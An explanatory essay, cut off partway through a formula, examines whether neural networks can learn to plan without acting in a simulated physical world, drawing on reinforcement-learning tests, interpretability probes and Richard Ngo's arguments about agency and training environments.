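# Can planning ability arise in agents that do not act in a simulated physical world?

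## What counts as planning, and what does it mean to act in a simulated physical world?

Planning is choosing what to do now by representing possible sequences of later steps and comparing where they lead. A chess player is planning when she turns down a free pawn because of what would follow four moves later, and so is a navigation program when it adds up travel times along several roads before recommending one. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, programmers wrote the planning procedure by hand. A neural network, by contrast, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the network does well at some task, and nobody specifies the method it ends up using. A network may therefore learn to plan without being programmed to, but it may also do very well without planning.

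Researchers disagree about which kinds of training produce planning ability. Some argue that a network learns to plan only if training rewards planning, and that this happens in rich environments where the network has to act. The usual example is a simulated physical world, a computer environment with space, objects and some physics, in which the learner has a location and can act. Others hold that board games, mathematical proofs, computer code or plain text can produce planning without simulated physics. Much of the dispute depends on what one counts as planning and on which part of a rich environment is supposed to produce it.

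### A three-step example

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The learner, or *agent*, acts on an *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical score called a *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

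When a problem has few states and actions, one can draw all of it as a graph, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, does with three states and two actions. A slightly larger graph can show the benefit of planning. From Start, the agent can go left to state A for a reward of 5, or right to state B for a reward of 1. From A, left leads to C (reward 1) and right to D (reward 0). From B, left leads to D (reward 2) and right to E (reward 0). In the third step, the agent has only one move, which gives a reward of 1 from C or D and 10 from E.

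| Route | First step | Second step | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Left, right | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Right, left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Right, right | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

A greedy agent, which always takes the larger immediate reward, goes left twice and ends with 7. An agent that adds up the rewards along each route before it moves finds the route worth 11, despite its two unattractive steps. To do this, it needs a *world model*. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines this as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions. Such a model can leave out almost everything about the world, and in this example it consists of nine arrows with a number on each.

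Whether looking ahead is worthwhile also depends on how much weight training gives to later rewards. The standard method multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so three rewards in a row count as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃. With γ = 0.9, the route through E is worth 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1 and going left twice is worth 6.71. With γ = 0.5, the values are 3.5 and 5.75, so the greedy route is correct. The two routes are equal at a γ of about 0.72. The *horizon* is the number of steps between a choice and the outcome that shows whether it was right. It therefore matters only to the extent that training gives weight to rewards that far ahead.

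An agent can also earn the 11 without planning, for example by memorising the sequence "right, right, exit". But a memorised sequence doesn't adapt when something goes wrong. If a glitch sends the agent to A on the first step, the memorised "right" then earns it less than "left" would.

A good reactive policy is harder to tell from a planner. Suppose the agent stores one number for each action in each state: at Start, 7 for left and 11 for right; at B, 3 for left and 10 for right; at A, 2 for left and 1 for right. In each state, it takes the action with the higher number. This agent recovers from the glitch and collects the most it can from every state, but it doesn't consider any later step when it chooses. It learned the numbers by trial and error, and the 11 at Start already includes the 10 it can collect at B. The simplest *model-free* agents, which are built without an explicit world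 model or search procedure and trained only to act well, work this way.

The difference shows when the world changes. Suppose the value of the exit from E falls from 10 to 0, and the agent learns this by visiting only E. A planner updates one arrow, adds up the routes again and goes left at Start. The stored number for going right at Start is still 11, and lowering it takes more trials.

### Tests of behaviour

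*The LoCA Regret* (2020), by van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, tests this difference experimentally. The map has a goal at each end, one worth 4 and the other 2, and the agent first learns to head for the 4. The experimenters then cut that reward to 1 and let the agent train only around the devalued goal, behind a one-way passage, so that it gets no new experience of the rest of the map. Afterwards they start it in the middle and count how often it heads for the goal worth 2. On a small grid, a learner with a world model and a thorough planning routine switched to that goal at once, even with its learning rate cut to a tenth. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, lost as much performance as if it had failed completely for about 14,900 training steps.

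Passing this test is harder to interpret than failing it because, as Van Seijen and colleagues note, very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), a later paper on the same test, states more directly that a perfect score shows that a method adapts, but shows little about whether it uses a model to do so.

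Two other behavioural tests matter more for networks whose training has finished. Both come from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which takes an explicitly behaviourist approach and lists abilities a planning agent should have, including learning from little data. The first test is whether the agent can cope with new layouts. If a program generates a fresh puzzle for every attempt, the agent cannot rely on remembered pairs of situation and action. The second is whether it can use extra thinking time. The experimenters force the agent to stand still for up to ten steps before its first move, which gives the network more computation but no new information. The wait should help an agent that can search deeper, but it does nothing for a pure lookup.

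Neither test is conclusive. If the tester redraws the graph's nine rewards for every attempt, each a whole number from 0 to 10, there are 11⁹ possible graphs, about 2.4 billion, far too many to memorise. A reactive policy can still do well with a shortcut such as "head for the side with the biggest exit". This works whenever one exit reward is much larger than all the other rewards, but it fails if the left-hand route gives 5, 4 and 3 and the right-hand route gives 1, 0 and 10, because the left-hand route totals 12 and the right-hand route only 11. If the tester draws few graphs like this, an agent that has never added up a route will get a high score. A strong test must deliberately include layouts where the best available shortcut and the best plan lead to different choices.

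A reactive policy can also look like a planner by copying one. In *When to Plan* (2026), a reactive policy learns by imitating routes from A\*, a classic search program that has an accurate model of the task. On tasks like those in its training, someone who saw only the routes might struggle to tell the policy from A\*. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly. If planning means representing and comparing later steps, the answer depends on what the network computes, which we can't determine from its routes alone.

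A network could also pass the thinking-time test without comparing plans. It might use the extra steps to work out which squares it can reach, which would help it.

### Tests of what happens inside

Researchers therefore also examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent with no explicit world model as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They tested a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each sits on a target.

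The experimenters first trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information out of the activations. For each square of the grid, the probe had to predict which direction the next box to leave that square would go, or that no box would ever leave it. The right answer is only known once the rest of the game is played, so a probe that predicts it early has found information about the future. But the probe might have worked out the answer from the board position instead of reading a prediction already present in the activations. As a control, the experimenters trained the same kind of probe on the raw board and compared the two.

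A probe can also succeed when a model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose outputs a probe could predict far ahead. Probes are also known to detect information that a network carries but never uses. And a network may represent the present without representing the future. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deliberately limit their definition of a world model to the current state of the world, excluding the effects of actions. They add that a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly without containing a model of the game in any useful sense.

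The stronger internal test is a *causal intervention*, which changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a network at Start carries a signal for "second step: right", and we overwrite it with "second step: left". The right-hand route is now worth 4 instead of 11, so a network that uses the signal to compare routes should switch its *first* step to left. Bush and colleagues did something similar in Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one. They wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route, added a signal favouring the long one, and checked whether the agent took the long route. Signals from random, untrained probes served as the control. They conclude that their agent does plan. Of their three conditions, evaluation is the hardest to establish. An intervention can show that a plan guides action, but their evidence that the network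 compares plans came largely from examples in which it dropped a blocked route and formed a different one.

The same logic applies to language models, networks that produce text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require that some internal feature encode a later token in advance, and that suppressing this feature both remove that token and change the tokens in between. Hanna and Ameisen set much the same requirement and give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so it did not choose that word in order to reach "Austin". Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that if changing the activations has an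 effect only right next to the word in question, the result fits a model that improvises just as well as one that plans.

### Who built the planner, and where it runs

*Designed search* is planning by a procedure that programmers wrote. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses designed search. It learns its world model from experience, but its designers wrote the search that runs on that model. *Learned planning* is planning that a network acquires in training. The dispute about environments is about learned planning. Strong play by a program with designed search is poor evidence in that dispute because programmers built the planning in.

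*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, in which an agent consults its model while choosing an action, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself between interactions with the real environment. A background planner could practice on its model of the graph overnight, store the resulting numbers, and simply look them up when it acts the next day. Only decision-time planning fits the definition of choosing *now* by comparing later steps.

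Learned planning can be latent or written out. *Latent planning* happens in the activations, without a written plan, and detecting it takes probes and interventions. *Written-out planning* happens in text that a language model generates before its answer or action. Anyone can read a written-out plan, but it may not be the reason for the answer that follows. Testing whether it is also takes an intervention, which is to alter the plan and see whether the answer changes.

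### What "rich environment" bundles together

In ordinary use, a "rich" environment is one with long horizons, varied situations and many ways to act. None of these requires simulated physics, but the standard examples are 3D worlds, which usually combine several features that could each encourage planning for a different reason.

One part of acting in a simulated physical world is physical content, meaning space, objects, and rules about how they move and block each other. Another is that the agent sees the results of its actions, and its choices change what it faces next. Some tasks with rewards lack this second part. *Reinforcement Learning* describes online advertising as a problem in which the system picks an advertisement for each web page and is rewarded with clicks. Its choice has no influence on which page comes next, so it has nothing to plan.

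Horizon length and variety are also separate features. Variety can mean new layouts within one game or different tasks. The last feature is the presence of opponents, who create situations that nobody designed and exploit a plan that ignores their responses.

The table scores five settings from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The scores are rough judgements, and choosing different tasks would change several of them.

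| Setting | Physical content | Acting and seeing the result | Long horizon | Variety | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus, for next-token prediction | 0: described, never simulated | 0 | 1: long arguments and plots, scored token by token | 2 | 0 |
| Chess | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1: one game, many positions | 2 |
| Sokoban | 1: a grid, walls, boxes that move when pushed | 2 | 2 | 1: one set of rules, many layouts | 0 |
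| Code interpreter | 0 | 2 | 1: from one line to a large project | 2 | 0 |
| 3D room with one fetching task | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Next-token prediction, in the top row, trains a model to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. The text is fixed, so a wrong guess does not change what the model sees next. A code interpreter, which runs code and returns the output or an error message, does respond to what the model writes, but it has no space or physics.

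Sokoban is hard to classify. The player occupies a square and pushes objects, so on a generous reading it is a tiny physical world with a single physical rule. But its difficulty comes from moves that can't be undone rather than from its physics. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable many moves before the agent runs out of time. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the agent earned 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, within a limit of 120 steps. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can therefore earn an immediate reward but block the way for the other boxes, much like taking the 5 on the left-hand arrow at Start.

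The 3D room has the most physical content but may reward planning the least. If the task is to fetch a ball in plain view, the agent only has to turn towards the ball and walk, however realistic the light and furniture are. If the ball is locked in a cupboard and the key is hidden in a box that the agent can open only once, the agent needs to plan, even though the room and its physics are the same.

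## Why might planning arise only in agents that act in a rich environment?

Getting a ball out of a locked cupboard takes more planning than picking up one in plain view, and the case for rich environments starts from differences like this. On this view, a network learns to plan where planning improves its score, which happens most when an agent has to act for a long time in complicated surroundings. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and philosopher who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, set out a detailed version of the argument in 2020. He was asking whether *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that does about as well as people on a wide range of tasks, would pursue goals of its own, and he discussed planning as part of pursuing a goal.

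### Planning as one component of agency

Ngo distinguished the objective that training rewards from the goals a system itself pursues. Insects maintain complex societies through instincts that evolution gave them, without needing to understand those societies. He thought the same was probably true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that learned to beat professional players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. They could be very good at winning without understanding what winning was or how their moves led to it.

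A system with goals of its own would need more than this. Ngo listed six abilities that together make up goal-directed agency.

| Component | What the system does | A case with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever splits a problem into parts and solves them in order |
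| Consequentialism | Picks a plan by the value of its outcome | A person who keeps a promise whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about events close by |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between an impulse and a resolution |
| Flexibility | Changes the plan as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but can't rethink it |

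He treated each component as a matter of degree. For example, navigation software is somewhat consequentialist because it sends drivers around congestion.

Comparing routes before moving requires two of Ngo's six abilities: what he called planning, which generates sequences of actions, and consequentialism, which ranks them by outcome. The other four matter much less. A network that pushes boxes around a Sokoban grid could compare routes without representing itself as part of the world or having goals that extend beyond the level. Ngo could therefore be right that full agency requires a rich environment, even if planning can arise in a much simpler one.

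### Selection in training

According to Ngo, a system develops these abilities only if its training selects for them, not merely by becoming more intelligent. Training doesn't build up an ability that never improves the score.

Ngo could imagine language models improving until they could answer questions no human can, while still lacking all six components. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but is hardly goal-directed in its own right. He also did not expect reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, to change this by itself. Such an agent might not develop full agency if most of its training consisted of answering questions.

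The pressure on a question-answering system to learn to plan depends on its training questions. Working out how a hospital should cut its waiting times over five years requires comparing courses of action, so training on many questions like this creates some pressure to learn to plan on somebody else's behalf. That pressure almost disappears if most of the questions are about capitals and dates.

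Looking ahead can help much more when choices depend on one another. Suppose a task consists of ten choices in a row, each depending on the ones before, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time succeeds in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its attempts. If looking ahead raises its accuracy to 95%, it succeeds in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which is more than five times as often. On ten unconnected questions with a mark for each, the same improvement would raise the average mark from 8 to 9.5, a gain of less than a fifth.

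Now suppose that training consists of single-step questions, of which only 2% need lookahead. Going from 80% to 95% on that 2% adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall score. But learning to plan may lower accuracy on the other 98%, because a network has limited capacity and the part that compares plans can't also store facts. If accuracy on those questions falls by half a percentage point, the overall score loses 0.49 points, which is more than even perfect answers to the lookahead questions would add (0.4 points). If 10% of the questions needed lookahead, going from 80% to 95% on them would add 1.5 points, and the loss on the rest would be only 0.45.

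The example assumes that the higher accuracy comes from looking ahead, but training rewards 95% accuracy however the network achieves it. A long chain of dependent choices therefore creates strong pressure to choose well, but this becomes pressure to plan only where a reactive policy can't do as well.

### Moravec's paradox

Ngo supported the premise about selection with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills that seem most complex to people are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. For example, computers played strong chess long before robots could walk reliably over rough ground. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how hard they are.

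Ngo extended the observation to motivation. Goals and desires are also old, deeply ingrained features of human thought, so it might be easier to build an AI that does scientific research than one that wants things. He suggested that understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us because our ancestors survived by acting on what they understood. A machine with a different history might understand the world without trying to change it.

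Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah, AI safety researchers, disputed this use of the paradox in comments in 2020. Apart from their objections, the paradox fits planning less well than desire. Working out a line of play ten moves deep is slow and tiring for people, but search programs such as A\* have done similar work for decades, so deliberate planning comes easily to machines, at least when programmers write the procedure. The paradox also concerns what is hard to build, not what training produces unprompted, which is the subject of the dispute about environments. Recognising objects in pictures is as ancient as any human skill, yet neural networks learned to do it well once they had enough labelled pictures.

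### The environments Ngo had in mind

After arguing that training must select for agency, Ngo asked which kinds would. He argued that humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment. The closest equivalent for AI would be reinforcement learning in a complex simulated 3D world. Agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better there, so training pushes them towards agency.

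Competition should favor planning even more strongly. An agent with opponents has to revise its plans when they respond, and it gains by considering more plans, over a longer period, than its rivals do. Ngo was less sure of the overall effect of having many agents interact. Interaction among humans also produced altruism, some of which has little to do with calculating outcomes.

He added an economic reason to expect this kind of training even if other kinds could also produce AGI. The broader a system's job, the more useful it is for the system to work out how to do things that nobody trained it to do. If several training methods work, companies will therefore tend to favour the one that produces the most agentic systems.

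Ngo allowed that extended conversations in a purely linguistic setting might serve in place of the 3D world, so he did not claim that planning arises only in agents that act in a simulated physical world. He also predicted that an AGI trained by model-free methods would end up planning with an implicit model, so he saw no need for designers to build in a planner. He wrote that highly intelligent agents would by default be able to make sophisticated plans, though they might not always do so. This last remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning needs selection, unless selection is needed mainly for the habit of planning.

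Richard Ngo later gave a reason for expecting more than memorised responses, without mentioning space or physics. He told Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a March 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but not when it faces long horizons, a wide range of environments or a shortage of data. A 3D world can supply all of these conditions at once, which may be why it is the standard example, but a theorem prover can also face long horizons, and a programming system can face great variety. If these are the conditions that matter, the physical features of a simulated world matter only to the extent that they make tasks longer or more varied.

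Elsewhere in the AXRP interview, Ngo argued from ability back to training. Criticising proposals for "myopic" AI, which would attend only to immediate results, he said that if a system is highly competent, there must have been some pressure on it to achieve things over long timeframes. This may well be true, but it can make the argument from selection impossible to test. If we conclude that training rewarded planning whenever we find a network that plans, no discovery could count against the theory. A fair test has to measure the reward for planning separately, by comparing a good planner's score with that of the best reactive policy on the same task. Simulations of predators and prey make a similar comparison between animals that plan and animals that act on habit.

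### Hard paths

Training may never find a planner, even where one would outscore every reactive policy. Ngo made this point in 2020 about general intelligence as a whole. We can picture each possible setting of a network's numbers as a point on a landscape, where the height is the network's error, or *loss*. Training starts at one point and takes small steps downhill. Ngo asked both how far the generally intelligent networks lie below the rest and whether the slopes lead down to them or into a shallower hollow, where training gets stuck because every small step goes uphill.

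The *easy paths hypothesis* is that in many environments general intelligence does far better than narrow skill and gradual improvement leads towards it. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare. If it is correct, most training will produce networks with narrow, specialised skills unless the environment has particular features that push training towards general intelligence. Ngo suggested opponents, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as possible features. He assumed training methods fairly similar to those of 2020 and networks with little knowledge built in by their designers.

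A reward can favour a behaviour in principle without selection producing it, as dog breeding shows. Ngo said on AXRP that breeding gives dogs, in some stylised sense, an incentive to take over the world, since a dog that ruled the world could secure whatever the breeder selects for. No breed has moved in that direction, because the small changes that breeders select lead to better herding or a gentler temper.

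The ten-choice task has the same difficulty. Early in training, an agent might get each choice right only 30% of the time, so it gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. At 40%, it succeeds about once in 9,500. That is about 18 times as often, but nearly every attempt still fails, so the agent gets almost no information about what it did right. A long chain of choices therefore makes planning very valuable to an agent that is already fairly good but does little to help a beginner. Designers can soften the problem by rewarding partial progress, as in Sokoban, but the agent may then learn to chase the partial rewards.

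Ngo had a similar worry about planning in particular. He said on AXRP that it seems really hard for a network to learn something like Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out many sequences of moves and estimates how good each is likely to be. Programmers can write it themselves, and he saw no reason not to use it where it helps. This is compatible with his prediction that model-free training leads to planning, because a network might compare a few abstract options without running anything like a tree search. But it suggests that the planning a network learns may be quite different from the planning programmers write.

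Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Researchers once thought chess required general intelligence, but the programs that mastered it were good only at chess. The same thing happened with Go and StarCraft. Neural networks are very good at doing exactly what they get feedback on, and large ones can memorise even random answers. Ngo expected *regularisation*, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training examples, to help. But he doubted that anyone knew whether it could produce the much broader generalisation that lets humans do mathematics without having evolved for it.

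This history is weaker evidence about planning than about general intelligence. If a chess network can't do anything else, what it learned doesn't transfer, but it may still have learned to plan within chess by comparing lines of play.

### Why human evolution is weak evidence

An apparent objection is that general intelligence evolved in early humans even though nobody designed their surroundings to produce it, so perhaps producing it isn't so hard.

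Ngo's reply was anthropic, meaning that it accounts for the fact that only existing observers can gather evidence. Suppose that creatures who ask where their intelligence came from eventually evolve on one in two planets with animal life, or on only one in a billion. In both cases, everyone who asks lives on a planet where such creatures evolved. We are therefore certain to find that our own environment was good enough under either the easy paths or the hard paths hypothesis, so this finding doesn't favour either. It proves that a suitable environment can exist, but is little evidence of how common such environments are.

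The details of human history are less helpful if they are unusual, and Ngo thought many of them were. He listed features that may have steered our ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, coordination in hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence required all of them together, researchers would have trouble recreating the combination, particularly since nobody knows whether the list is complete. Some would also be hard to simulate. Ngo doubted that designers could easily build a world in which an agent can use objects as flexibly as a hand can, and even advanced video games don't come close to this.

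Ngo proposed a thought experiment to get around the bias. An animal species is given as many neurons as humans have, without added weight or energy use, and keeps its body as it is. Only its brain then evolves, for a hundred million years or so, with no humans around. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expected that most would not develop advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws, because they are too solitary for communication to matter much, can't handle complex tools, or would soon dominate their surroundings so thoroughly that further intelligence brought little benefit.

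One commenter summarised this as saying that elephants didn't become as intelligent as humans, even though they are long-lived, social and able to handle objects. Ngo corrected this, saying he had claimed that elephants *wouldn't* have become that intelligent given the chance. The fact that they *didn't* is very weak evidence, because whichever species became intelligent first would be the one to ask why the others hadn't. This selection bias still partly affects the thought experiment. Other animals share much of our ancestry, and some ancient trait such as sexual selection may have been essential to our intelligence and would be missing from a training environment by default.

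The bias should matter less for planning than for general intelligence. Observers who ask about their origins have to be intelligent, so their own lineage must contain whatever intelligence requires, but other lineages don't have to contain planners. A distantly related animal that learned to plan is therefore better evidence than we are, although the shared ancestry that Ngo pointed out weakens this evidence somewhat.

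### What commenters said about text

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was the hardest case for the argument to explain at the time. From a fixed collection of text, it had learned to do many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argued that this showed how much a system could learn from an environment made of human language. He thought that GPT-3's design limited it, and that a better-designed system trained on the same text might reach AGI.

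Ngo agreed that AI has an advantage over early humans because it doesn't have to invent language before learning from it. He was less sure about reasoning, and thought it plausible that a model trained only on language would stop improving before it could reason. GPT-3 did well on language while arguably being unable to reason. He considered this the same type of evidence as a chess program that can't reason, though significantly weaker evidence. He expected network designs to become more powerful but also more general, so what a network learned would depend to a significant extent on its environment.

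Shah broadly shared this view of where reasoning comes from, but he wasn't willing to claim that larger models trained on text would fail to reason. He also said GPT-3's generality had made him think it more likely that designing a suitable environment wouldn't be very hard. Ngo conceded the point and said GPT-3 had also moved him towards thinking that the environment mattered less than he had believed.

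Another commenter objected that environments weren't what held researchers back. The commenter pointed out that a lack of good simulators hadn't held back work on Go, and that many existing games remained unsolved. Ngo replied that progress on existing tasks was the wrong measure, because the right environment might lead to AGI much faster than any of those tasks. He accepted that the claim was weaker for 2020 than for the following decades.

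Adam Gleave, a machine learning researcher, asked in the 2020 comments whether anyone could train very advanced systems without interaction. If not, the distinction between a pure question-answerer and an agent would not hold, because every system advanced enough to matter would have spent part of its training acting and observing the results. Ngo himself had said it was very uncertain which training methods would work best for AGI.

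Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, described a spectrum of training that runs from static text to control of robot limbs. A spectrum is more useful than a choice between text and worlds because conversation lies in between. But both feedback on the system's actions and physical content increase along this spectrum, and the two can occur separately. A code interpreter, for example, provides a lot of feedback but has little physical content. An experiment that compared static text with a robot arm therefore couldn't show which of the two made the difference.

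### Code and mathematics before agents

Ngo also said in a 2020 comment that he expected AI to become good at code and mathematics before it became agentic. He held a similar view in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI could threaten human survival. Ngo expected the existing trend in AI to continue until after machines were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research, and he took Yudkowsky to disagree. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily accept a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before any catastrophe, but he considered designing nanomachinery a problem of a different order.

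Ngo's reason, given on AXRP, is that humans evolved in an environment that rewarded things like expanding into new territory, gathering resources and fighting, so they are specialised for those things. That environment did not reward mathematical research, and people are probably far from the best possible at it. Machines might therefore overtake us in mathematical research first.

The expectation concerns agency as a whole, and planning may not develop at the same time. A ten-step proof in which every step has to be correct has the same structure as the ten-choice task. If dependent choices over a long horizon select for planning, then training on proofs or on programs that have to run should select for it too. A system might learn to compare lines of proof many steps ahead without having any goals beyond the proof. Later results on code and mathematics can therefore support Ngo's view of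 agency while counting against the idea that planning needs a physical world.

### DeepMind and embodied data

The belief in rich environments also shaped what researchers chose to build. In Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Ngo recalled being struck by how little DeepMind worked on language during his time there, in the years up to 2020. He said its leaders really believed that a system needs "grounded, embodied data" to be intelligent, meaning experience from having a real or simulated body in a world. Even the language work mostly took place in simulators, where researchers used words to steer agents.

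Ngo remembered the team studying groups of interacting agents as the most convinced of this view. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had improved by playing against itself, and the natural next step was to have agents play each other in more complex environments. This is one former employee's memory, several years on, and it concerns intelligence in general. It also shows that the view rested partly on a real success, though in a board game without any simulated physics.

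Researchers outside DeepMind expected more from language. Ngo recalled a Facebook paper, perhaps by the language researcher Tomas Mikolov, whose argument was roughly that language is all a system needs. He described this as basically the opposite of DeepMind's view.

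## Why might planning arise without a rich environment to act in?

Planning might not require a simulated physical world, even if language alone is not enough. Long chains of choices that depend on one another also occur in non-physical settings.

### Proofs, programs and puzzles

One simple puzzle consists of a single number, which starts at 3. The player has three moves to turn it into 10, and each move either doubles the number or subtracts 1. A player who always moves as close to 10 as possible goes to 6, then 12, then 11, and loses. Of the eight possible sequences, only "double, subtract, double" works, by way of 6 and 5. The second move leads away from 10, so the player has no reason to make it without considering the third.

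Having a robot act out this puzzle with a pile of stones wouldn't change which sequence wins or how badly the nearest-number rule does. How much a planner can outperform the best reactive policy depends on which states lead to which others and what each is worth, whether the states are rooms, equations or board positions.

Mathematics has many steps like the subtraction. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. If we know only that the sum for one case is some square, we can't show that the next sum is a square too. We can if we set out to prove the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n², because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Choosing the harder claim looks like a step backwards until one sees how it helps later. Programmers face similar choices when they pick a data format that every later function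 will have to use.

A long chain of steps isn't enough for planning to arise, though. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 steps, each of which depends on the carry from the one before, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. But there is only one correct thing to do at each step, so there are no alternatives to compare.

In physical space, an agent can often follow a simple rule instead of planning, since walking towards a thing usually brings the agent closer to it. Algebra has fewer such rules, so planning may help more with a hard proof than in a large 3D landscape. The lack of simple rules also makes learning harder, because a beginner whose proof fails at the third line may get no useful feedback. Pressure to plan can therefore exist without physics, but training may not produce a planner as easily.

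Tan and Jaiswal (2023) observe in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that researchers who expect reinforcement learning to lead to AGI generally emphasize sufficiently complex tasks and sufficient resources, not a body. Tan and Jaiswal themselves think a body is essential.

### Predicting what planners write

Next-token prediction involves no actions, but the people who wrote the training text were often planning. A crime novelist, for example, may decide who the murderer is before planting the clues. A model that inferred what an author was working toward could more accurately predict the words leading up to it.

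Training penalises a model more when it gives the actual next token a lower probability. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and four bits for 1/16. As an invented example, take a passage of 100 tokens in which 98 depend on grammar, topic and facts, and 2 depend on the author's plan. Early in training, the penalty might be 4 bits for each of the 98 ordinary tokens and 6 for each of the other two, so the plan-dependent tokens account for 12 bits out of 404, or 3% of the total. Later, the model has cut the penalty on ordinary tokens to 1 bit each but has learned nothing about plans, so the same 12 bits are now 11% of the total. This share will grow whenever a model learns the easier things first.

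In a related argument, Ngo told Yudkowsky that a network which memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, this gradually produces a world model. Ngo admitted that he had moved towards this view only after seeing the GPT models, which makes their success weaker support for it. Yudkowsky replied that one could believe all this and still doubt that networks of that kind would keep getting deeper.

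The weak point of the argument is that recognising a plan is much easier than making one. If a recipe begins with separating eggs and whisking the whites, a reader who has seen similar recipes can guess that folding comes later without comparing ways of making a soufflé. Imitating surface patterns in the text may be enough to predict what comes next.

The record of a chess game between strong players is a harder case. In a position that has never occurred before, the most reliable way to predict the next move may be to work out which move is best, and the record doesn't include the lines that the player considered and rejected. Rules of thumb such as "players usually recapture" will still predict many moves. The player may have thought for twenty minutes, while a standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If comparing the possible moves takes more computation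 than that, the model can at best learn an approximation that takes less.

Predicting text also differs from steering it. The training text is fixed, so training never rewards the model for bringing about a particular ending, and any plan it represents is the plan of the text's author. When the model writes, it uses its predictions to choose each word, so a representation of where the text is heading can influence the words that lead there. Researchers have examined text-trained models directly to find out how far they go beyond surface imitation.

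### A theorem about capable agents

A third argument comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), who proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. They were replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and reacting without any internal representation.

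The environment in the theorem is abstract, and none of the conditions require space or physics. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the chance that an action in a given state leads to a given result never changes. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

Goals consist of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state at the next step". Sub-goals can come in a sequence, and a goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent's chance of achieving any goal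 up to depth n is at least 80% of the highest chance any agent could have.

Now let P be the true probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most:

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

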